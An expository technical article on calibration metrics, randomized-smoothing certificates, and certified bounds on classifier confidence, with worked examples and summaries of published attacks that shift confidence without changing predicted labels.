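# Certified bounds on classifier confidence and calibration under input perturbation

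## Confidence, calibration and certified robustness

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or medical scans, into a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which return each label with a score, the probability they assign to it. People use this score to make decisions. A hospital can pass low-scoring diagnoses to a doctor, and a car can rely on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector returns a low score. An attacker can undermine such decisions by making a small change to the input. The best-known attacks change the label, but an attacker can also raise or lower the score without changing the label.

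A certified bound on confidence is a proven limit on how much a classifier's confidence can change when its input changes by no more than a stated amount. Researchers first proved such limits for predicted labels, and the bounds on confidence reuse most of the same methods. They also draw on earlier work on calibration, in which weather forecasters asked whether events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

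### Confidence and calibration

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible labels, a network first computes $K$ unbounded numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns these into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the label with the largest score, and that score is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first label with confidence 0.67.

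Nothing in the softmax formula ensures that predictions with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Calibration is the name for that match between confidence and the observed frequency of correct predictions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

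For a calibrated classifier, one expects 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be right. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were poorly calibrated and mostly overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. More recently, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent image classifiers and found them underconfident on ordinary test images, where they were right more often than their confidence implied.

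### Two ways to score it

A network's confidences rarely take the same value twice, so nobody can check the equation above value by value on a finite test set. The usual way round this is to sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

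$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Take five predictions and five bins of width 0.2:

| Prediction | Confidence | Correct? | Bin | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0025 |
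| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.0900 |
| 5 | 0.65 | no | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4225 |

The top bin holds three predictions with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.233. The bin below holds two, with mean confidence 0.675 and accuracy 0.5, a gap of 0.175. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.21.

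That number depends on the bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same five predictions give 0.23. With twenty bins of width 0.05, each prediction has its own bin and the ECE is 0.39. The effect is smaller on a real test set, but it never disappears completely. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the user's choice of bins among the measure's weaknesses, along with the averaging, which can hide a single very wrong prediction. Some authors use bins that hold equal numbers of predictions instead of bins of equal width. A survey, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the quantity is always computed from a sample.

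The ECE also does not show the direction of the error, because its formula takes absolute values. Both bins in the example are overconfident, but an underconfident classifier could have the same ECE of 0.21. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore splits the error into overconfident and underconfident parts.

The Brier score needs no bins. In its top-label form it is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the correctness $c_i$ of the prediction, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

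$$\text{TLBS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

The last column of the table sums to 1.2475, so the top-label Brier score of the five predictions is 0.2495. Lower is better for both measures.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a second classifier gives each of its five predictions confidence 0.6 and gets three right. Its ECE is 0, since accuracy and confidence are both 0.6 in the only occupied bin. Its Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the first classifier's, because identical confidences do not separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and this ability to separate, which the literature calls refinement.

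### Accuracy does not determine calibration

Accuracy does not determine the ECE. Both classifiers above get three out of five right, but one has an ECE of 0.21 and the other an ECE of 0. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, with two datasets in which every prediction is correct. Confidence is always 0.5 in the first and always 1 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The ECE does not determine accuracy either. If every prediction in the first dataset were wrong, accuracy would drop from 100% to zero and the ECE would stay at 0.5.

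Real models show the same pattern, though less clearly. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, Hekler and colleagues found that the more accurate of two networks was worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive constant fitted on held-out data. This lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 without changing any predicted label, because dividing by a positive constant leaves the largest logit the largest. For example, at temperature 2 the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51.

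Harmless rescaling can change calibration substantially without changing accuracy, and an adversarial perturbation of the input can do the same. A proof that accuracy is robust to such perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee that calibration is.

### Attacks and certificates

Let $\delta$ be the change an attacker makes to an input $x$. The perturbation ball of radius $R$ around $x$ is the set of all inputs $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 \le R$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an example for images with pixel values from 0 to 255. If the radius is 1.0 after these values are rescaled to between 0 and 1, an attacker can change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

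An attack searches this ball for an input on which the classifier misbehaves. A successful search proves that such an input exists, but a failed one does not rule it out, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that the ball contains no such input, so no attack within the ball can succeed.

For years researchers proposed defences, tested them against known attacks, and reported good results, but stronger attacks then broke many of them. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, has held up best. Even so, when a prediction survives an attack, we know only that this particular attack did not find a way to change it. Attacks and certificates bound worst-case confidence and calibration error from opposite sides. For example, the highest ECE that an attack achieves is a lower bound on the true worst case, while a valid certificate gives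 an upper bound. When the two bounds are far apart, either the attack is weak or the certificate is loose, and we cannot tell which from the bounds alone.

Certification methods are either exact or conservative. An exact method always determines correctly whether the ball contains a bad input. A conservative method either proves that it contains none or gives no answer, which can happen even when the ball is safe. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, which is far too small for ImageNet. Their own method is conservative and does not analyse the network at all.

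### Randomized smoothing

Start from any classifier $f$, the base classifier. To classify $x$, make many copies of it, add fresh random Gaussian noise to each copy, run $f$ on all of them, and return the label that comes up most often. This new procedure is the smoothed classifier $g$. Formally,

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\bigl(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

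where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The vote share of a label is the probability in this formula: the fraction of noisy copies, in the limit of infinitely many, on which $f$ returns that label. Write $p_A$ for the vote share of the winning label at $x$. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues, in its simplest form, states that if $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ returns the same label for every input within distance

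$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$ because a standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with probability 0.95.

Suppose an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The noisy copies shift by $\delta$ too, and the predicted label stays the same if the base classifier $f$ still returns it on more than half of them. The only thing known about $f$ is $p_A$, the share of noisy copies of $x$ on which it returns that label. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the base classifier whose share falls the most under the shift, among all those with share $p_A$ at $x$.

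Such a classifier should place its region for the winning label where the old cloud is dense and the new cloud is thin. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along the direction of $\delta$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, then gives the answer: the worst region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For the half-space to catch a share $p_A$ of the old cloud, its boundary must lie at distance $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Once the cloud has moved by $\|\delta\|$, the share is

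$$\Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma} \right)$$

and this stays above one half exactly as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any real base classifier does at least as well as the half-space, so the radius holds for all of them.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote share of at least 0.95, the radius is 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41. The winning label keeps a share of at least 0.80 after a move of 0.2 towards the boundary, and at least 0.52 after a move of 0.4. The radius grows slowly at first and then quickly as the vote share nears 1. It is 0.32 at a share of 0.90, 0.58 at 0.99 and 0.77 at 0.999.

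The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size or another kind of program. It is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the given vote share would lose the label. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about $f$. The radius can still understate the robustness of a particular classifier. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label everywhere, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius. For a linear classifier with two labels, however, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

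The formula above treats all the other labels as a single class, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also does. The full theorem keeps the runner-up's vote share $p_B$ separate and gives $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, which can be larger when the votes are spread over several labels. For example, if the winner has a share of 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.20, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.25$, while the two-class version gives none.

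The label certificate is based on counting the labels predicted for noisy copies of the input. The same reasoning applies to the average of the softmax scores over those copies, which gives bounds on confidence.

### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute the vote share of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first runs the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, 100 by default, to guess which label will win. It then draws a fresh batch, 100,000 by default, and counts how often that label comes up. It uses this count to compute a lower limit on the true vote share with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound the success rate behind a series of yes-or-no trials. If the lower limit is above one half, the procedure puts it into the radius formula and returns the label with its radius. Otherwise it abstains. With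 100,000 copies, the label needs about 50,500 votes for the procedure to return a radius. *RRISE* (2026) still describes this lower limit and formula as the standard approach.

The failure probability, $\alpha$, is the maximum chance that random sampling produces a wrong certificate. Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.001. If the procedure returns a label and a radius, then with probability at least 99.9% over the random noise, the smoothed classifier returns that label everywhere within that radius. A smaller $\alpha$ moves the lower limit on the label's share of votes further below the observed share, while using more noisy copies brings it closer. To certify a share of 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.001$, the label needs roughly 95,200 of 100,000 votes. With only 100 copies, 95 votes give a lower limit of about 0.84, and the radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ shrinks from 0.41 to 0.25.

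Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose the base classifier returns the same label on every copy. The true vote share may well be 1, which would mean an infinite radius. But a slightly lower share would also produce $n$ matching votes fairly often, and the best lower limit that the data support is the share $p$ for which $p^n = \alpha$, so $p = \alpha^{1/n}$. The largest radius the procedure can ever return is therefore

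$$R_{\max} = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$$

If all $n = 100{,}000$ noisy copies agree and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower limit on the top-class probability is 0.99993, and its inverse normal value is about 3.81. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the maximum certified radius is therefore 0.95. Even a million copies, all in agreement, would raise it only to about 1.09.

The ceiling is clear in Cohen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten categories. They measure certified accuracy at radius $r$, the fraction of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The second column below follows from the formula for $R_{\max}$.

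| σ | Ceiling on the radius | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

At $\sigma = 0.25$ a quarter of the images have a certified radius of at least 0.75, and none reaches 1.0. Increasing the noise raises the largest radius that can be certified, but it lowers accuracy on unattacked images from 83% to 47% (the $r = 0$ column).

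On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of about 14, more than thirty times the radius of 0.41 in the worked example. A network trained only on clean images will often misclassify copies this noisy, and its vote shares will be too low to certify much. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but useful radii require one that classifies noisy images well, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists this dependence on noise-augmented training as one of the method's two main limitations. Sampling is also slow, with one certificate taking 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet using 2019 hardware.

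### What the failure probability covers

Certification is too slow for everyday use, so Cohen and colleagues give a faster procedure that only predicts. It draws fewer noisy copies and abstains unless the leading label is far enough ahead of the runner-up, with the threshold set so that it returns a label other than the true winner with probability at most $\alpha$. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the procedure abstain most of the time by moving the input to just inside the certified radius, where the winning label may have barely more than half the votes. The certificate still holds, since it concerns the ideal smoothed classifier with infinitely many copies.

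An $\alpha$ of 0.001 limits the chance of a wrong certificate for each input separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could well contain up to ten wrong certificates. This matters little for an average such as certified accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues prove a correction for it. For the 42% in the table at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $r = 0.5$, the correction gives a true certified accuracy of at least 41.8%, with a further one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

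The simplest way to support the stronger claim that all 10,000 certificates hold at once is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of claims (the Bonferroni correction) and certify each image at a failure probability of one in ten million. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 0.95 to 0.90.

A radius that uses both the winner's and the runner-up's vote shares requires simultaneous bounds on several shares. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier papers divided the overall failure probability $\alpha$ among too few of them. They give a counterexample to splitting $\alpha$ in two and show that the correct divisor is the number of classes, unless the unlikely classes are first grouped together, as in their method. Without that grouping, a classifier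 with a thousand labels needs a failure probability of one in a million for each label to keep an overall $\alpha$ of 0.001.

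## Why a certified label says little about confidence

A large certified radius does not necessarily mean that the classifier has high confidence in its prediction. The two are easier to confuse because papers on randomized smoothing use the word "confidence" for three different numbers.

### Three numbers called confidence

The first number is the vote share, which alone sets the certified radius. The second is the averaged score, the mean softmax score that the base classifier gives a label over the same noisy copies. The third is what statisticians call the confidence level, $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the failure probability. The user sets it, usually to 0.999, before looking at any image, so it is the same for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one. Only the averaged score is the probability that the smoothed classifier gives to a label.

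*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with two labels that returns the same label on 95% of the noisy copies but scores it only slightly above the other label each time. Suppose its score for that label is 0.51 on those copies and 0.49 on the rest. The vote share is 0.95, which gives a certified radius of 0.41 at $\sigma = 0.25$. The averaged score is 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.509, only slightly above 0.5. The vote share doesn't reflect this low confidence because a copy with a score of 0.51 counts as much as a copy with a score of 0.99.

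The mismatch can also go the other way. Here are three two-label classifiers at $\sigma = 0.25$, leaving sampling error aside:

| Scores for the winning label on the noisy copies | Vote share | Averaged score | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on 95% of copies, 0.49 on the rest | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 on 55% of copies, 0.45 on the rest | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.51 on 60% of copies, 0.01 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

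The label that wins the vote has an averaged score of 0.31, while the other label's is 0.69. The rule for picking the label therefore matters. Kumar and colleagues take both the label and the confidence from the averaged scores, so the confidence is always the chosen label's own score. Emde and colleagues pick the label by vote but define the confidence as the largest averaged score. In a case like this one, their definitions would give a confidence of 0.69 to a label whose own averaged score is 0.31.

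The winning score on any noisy copy is at least 0.5 with two labels, but it can be barely above 0.001 with a thousand. A classifier with many labels could therefore return the same label on every noisy copy and reach the largest certified radius that sampling allows, even though its confidence in that label is close to zero.

### Radius against score on real images

Kumar and colleagues plotted each image's softmax score against its certified radius for two networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, both smoothed at $\sigma = 0.25$. They found very little correlation on either dataset.

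In the CIFAR-10 plot, some images have high scores and small radii, while in the ImageNet plot, many have low scores and large radii. A lot of these ImageNet images have a radius of about 0.95, the largest that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies at this noise level. Kumar and colleagues suggest that ImageNet scores are lower because the probability is spread over many more classes. They also compared images that had a small radius and a high score with images that had a large radius and a low score, and saw no pronounced visual difference.

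The experiment covers only one noise level and two networks, so it does not exclude a stronger correlation elsewhere, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect one in general. A user who wants to know how sure a smoothed classifier is has to look at the averaged score, which needs a separate certificate. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method for certifying this score does not guarantee calibration.

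### Attacks that change the confidence and keep the label

If a fixed label tightly constrained confidence, an attacker who could not change the label could do little harm to the confidence estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) tested this on ordinary, unsmoothed networks in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), they were the first to attack the uncertainty measure itself.

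The attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. For each image, it computes the gradient of the confidence and takes a single step up or down that gradient. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image, so accuracy cannot change. The attacker needs the true labels, or good estimates of them from another model.

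An attack with full access to a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the Brier score from 0.336 to 0.718 while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. (This version of the score sums over all labels and can reach 2, so it is not comparable with the top-label version.) The average change was 0.0022, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong after the attack. This matters to anyone who acts only on the most confident predictions, and Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is surest about.

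The attack also worked without the target network's gradients. Galil and El-Yaniv computed gradients on ten other ResNet-50s and used the target only to check labels. With a larger maximum change of 0.05, the target's Brier score still rose to 0.656.

Emde and colleagues generalised this into a family of four attacks. Each one solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; -\eta \, \log f_{\omega}(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and an unchanged predicted label}$$

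The constraint $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker chooses a label $\omega$, either the true one or the predicted one, and a direction $\eta$. The attack lowers that label's score if $\eta = +1$ and raises it if $\eta = -1$. The true and predicted labels are the same when the prediction is right. When it is wrong, lowering the true label's score leaves more probability for the other labels, which tends to raise confidence in the wrong answer. Lowering the true label's score is therefore close to what Galil and El-Yaniv did.

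Emde and colleagues ran up to 100 gradient steps per image, stopping when the label was about to change. They attacked a PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each in standard and adversarially trained versions. The error below is the ECE in percent, computed using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

| Training | Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 3/255 |
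|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 3.06 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Standard | raise true label | 2.49 | 1.06 | 10.62 |
| Standard | lower true label | 18.79 | 47.23 | 46.92 |
| Standard | raise predicted label | 5.19 | 23.72 | 23.73 |
| Standard | lower predicted label | 11.87 | 25.17 | 27.84 |
| Adversarial | none | 20.69 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Adversarial | raise true label | 21.84 | 7.36 | 8.51 |
| Adversarial | lower true label | 23.51 | 11.62 | 12.21 |
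| Adversarial | raise predicted label | 11.92 | 0.91 | 3.42 |
| Adversarial | lower predicted label | 25.59 | 13.54 | 14.28 |

On ImageNet at 2/255, adversarial training helps a great deal. The worst of the four attacks raises calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% for the standard network, but only from 9.03% to 13.54% for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has a higher calibration error without any attack (20.69%) than the standard network has under its worst attack (18.79%). Emde and colleagues trained this network against changes of up to 3/255 and attacked it at 8/255, which puts it at a disadvantage under attack, but its error without an attack does not depend on the attack size.

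Attacks that raise the predicted label's score reduce the calibration error of the adversarially trained networks in every column. On ImageNet at 2/255, the error falls from 9.03% to 0.91%. Lowering the same score increases the error. One would expect this pattern from an underconfident network, whose calibration improves when its confidence rises. The standard ImageNet network started out close to calibrated, and either raising or lowering its confidence increases the error to around 24%.

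Raising the true label's score also lowers the ECE of the standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 2/255, and that of the adversarially trained ImageNet network at both perturbation sizes. At 3/255, the ECE of the standard ImageNet network rises to 10.62%. This may be because the attack has to keep the predicted label the same, so it cannot correct a wrong prediction. It can only raise the true label almost level with the wrong one, which may leave the wrong label's confidence near 0.5. If every right prediction had confidence 1 and the 24% that are wrong had confidence 0.5, the ECE would be 12%.

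These results do not carry over directly to smoothed classifiers, because none of the networks was smoothed and the perturbations are large compared with the radii that label certificates cover. If every pixel value of a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 3.0, three times the largest radius that smoothing at $\sigma = 0.25$ can certify. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the length is up to 1.7. The results do show that a fixed label, by itself, places almost no limit on calibration error. A confidence certificate is needed to bound how far an averaged score can move within a certified radius.

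### Why testing with attacks cannot settle the matter

The table contains evidence that the attacks miss the worst case. Lowering the true label's score on the standard ImageNet network gave an error of 47.23% at 2/255 and 46.92% at 3/255. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 3/255, so the true worst case at 3/255 must be at least 47.23%. The attack may miss it partly because it optimises each image's score separately, while the ECE depends on how all the predictions are grouped into bins.

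Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out how bad things could get for an attacker with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attacker would give every wrong prediction confidence 1 and every right prediction the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$ for $K$ labels. With accuracy $q$, the ECE is then

$$(1 - q) \cdot 1 + q \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

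For a thousand labels and an accuracy of 76%, the upper bound is 99.9%. The worst case for the standard network at 2/255 is therefore between 47.23% and 99.9%, and the attacks cannot lower that upper bound.

A stronger search for perturbations can find considerably higher calibration error. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Their attacker adds or removes links at the target node to lower its confidence without changing its label. A direct adaptation of the earlier image attacks often stopped early, because the link that lowered the confidence most also flipped the label. Dang and colleagues added a term that steers the search away from such links, a step that restores the label if it flips, and a search that keeps several candidates at once. On the same network,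 calibrated by temperature scaling, and the same citation dataset, PubMed, the adapted attack produced an ECE of 0.074 and the improved one an ECE of 0.135.

In a test on 100 nodes, the improved attack succeeded on all 100 and the adapted one on 76. Another gradient-based method, which took far longer to run, succeeded on none, so an evaluator using only that method would have recorded perfect robustness. Yet changing links at random succeeded on every node.

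A badly calibrated model can also mislead the attacker. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studies text classifiers, where an attack swaps words or characters until the label changes. Dividing the logits of DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, by a very small temperature raised its mean confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. This changed none of its labels, so the model was exactly as vulnerable as before. Yet its accuracy under TextFooler, a standard word-swapping attack, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

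The attack failed because it selects word swaps by how much they change the score, and almost no swap changes a score stuck near 1. To get around this, Raina and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out data, searched for adversarial texts on the rescaled copy of the model, and then gave those texts to the original model. Its accuracy dropped back to 17.82%.

Developers can produce this effect by accident. Raina and colleagues found that one adversarial training method, which normalises the gradients, made the model almost always predict with confidence near 100%. The model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%, apparently three times that of the ordinary model, but fell to 18.36% after the attacker recalibrated the model. These attacks tried to change the label. The label-preserving attacks on images also follow changes in the score, so a score stuck near 100% would probably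 hamper them too, though Raina and colleagues did not test this.

The general advice is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) calls for an adaptive attack alongside a standard one, because detectors of adversarial inputs often fail once the attacker knows how they work. But an adaptive attack is still a search, and the evaluator has to guess the right adaptation. Raina and colleagues also made an underconfident version of their model, with scores of almost exactly 50% for each of the two labels. Recalibrating it on held-out data, which had worked against the overconfident version, left accuracy under TextFooler at 21.89%. Accuracy returned to 17.82% only when they searched directly for the temperature that hurt the model most.

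## Bounds on the averaged score from randomized smoothing

Kumar and colleagues prove two bounds on how far an averaged score can move when an attacker changes the input by at most $R$. Each bound uses scores from a sample of noisy copies of the unattacked image, and holds for any base classifier consistent with the information it uses. The mean-based bound uses only the average of the sampled scores, while the distribution-based bound uses all of them.

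Fix one label, usually the predicted one, and write $h(z)$ for the softmax score that the base classifier gives this label on an input $z$. The averaged score is

$$\bar{h}(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x + \varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

### The worst case for a given average

When an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the averaged score, like a vote share, falls most if the base classifier's high scores lie where noisy copies become less likely.

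Let $X$ be a noisy copy of $x$ and $Y$ a noisy copy of $x + \delta$, with densities $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$. Let $S$ be the set of points where the ratio $\mu_Y / \mu_X$ is at most some number $t$, so that $S$ holds the points that lose the most probability. Kumar and colleagues adapt the Neyman–Pearson lemma to scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{if } \; \mathbb{E}[h(X)] \ge P(X \in S), \quad \text{then } \; \mathbb{E}[h(Y)] \ge P(Y \in S)$$

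The right-hand sides are the average scores of an extreme classifier that gives the label a score of 1 inside $S$ and 0 outside it. By the lemma, if another classifier's average is at least as high before the move, it is at least as high afterwards.

The proof takes the difference between the two averages after the move:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(Y)] - P(Y \in S) = \int_{S^c} h \, \mu_Y \, dz \; - \int_{S} (1 - h) \, \mu_Y \, dz$$

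The first integral is the contribution to the average score of $h$ from outside $S$, where the extreme classifier scores zero. The second is the amount by which $h$ falls short of the extreme classifier inside $S$. Outside $S$ the density $\mu_Y$ is larger than $t \mu_X$, and inside $S$ it is at most $t \mu_X$, so replacing $\mu_Y$ by $t \mu_X$ in both integrals cannot increase the right-hand side. The result is $t \, (\mathbb{E}[h(X)] - P(X \in S))$, which is nonnegative by assumption.

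For Gaussian noise, $S$ is a half-space at right angles to $\delta$, as in the proof of the label certificate. If we choose $S$ to catch a share $\bar{h}(x)$ of the copies of $x$, it catches a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the copies of $x + \delta$. A mirror-image lemma, with $S$ on the side that gains probability, gives the upper limit. For every $x'$ within distance $R$ of $x$,

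$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar{h}(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

This mean-based bound resembles the formula for vote shares, with the averaged score in place of the share. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* still uses bounds of this form.

### Estimating the average

The true average is as unknowable as the true vote share, so it has to come from $m$ noisy copies. Scores are not yes-or-no votes, and the Clopper–Pearson method does not apply directly. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of independent measurements between 0 and 1 can stray from its true value. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the true average is no lower than

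$$\underline{e} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} h(x + \varepsilon_j) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the amount subtracted is 0.0059. Replacing $1/\alpha$ with $2/\alpha$ gives a lower and an upper limit that hold simultaneously at the same total $\alpha$, and raises the amount to 0.0062.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, $R = 0.25$ and a sample mean of 0.90, the true average lies between 0.8938 and 0.9062. The inverse normal values of these two bounds are 1.247 and 1.317, and $R/\sigma$ is 1. An attacker who can move the input by 0.25 might therefore push the averaged score as low as $\Phi(1.247 - 1) \approx 0.60$ or as high as $\Phi(1.317 + 1) \approx 0.99$.

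Little of this width comes from sampling. Even if we knew that the average was exactly 0.90, the lower limit on the attacked score would be only 0.61, so a sharper statistical inequality barely helps here. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the scores and gives narrower limits than Hoeffding's when that variance is small. If all the sampled scores lay between 0.88 and 0.92, a version that estimates the variance from the sample would shrink the sampling margin from 0.006 to about 0.0004, but it would raise the lower limit by only about 0.01.

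The rest of the width comes from the extreme classifier in the proof. If we know only that the average is 0.90, the classifier might give the label a score of 1 on 90% of the copies and 0 on the other 10%, with all the zeros on the side the attacker moves towards.

### The same bound as a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, had already proved a result that gives the same formulas by another route. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Their lemma is that for any base score $h$ between 0 and 1, the function $\Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz:

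$$\bigl| \Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x')) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar{h}(x)) \bigr| \le \frac{\|x' - x\|_2}{\sigma}$$

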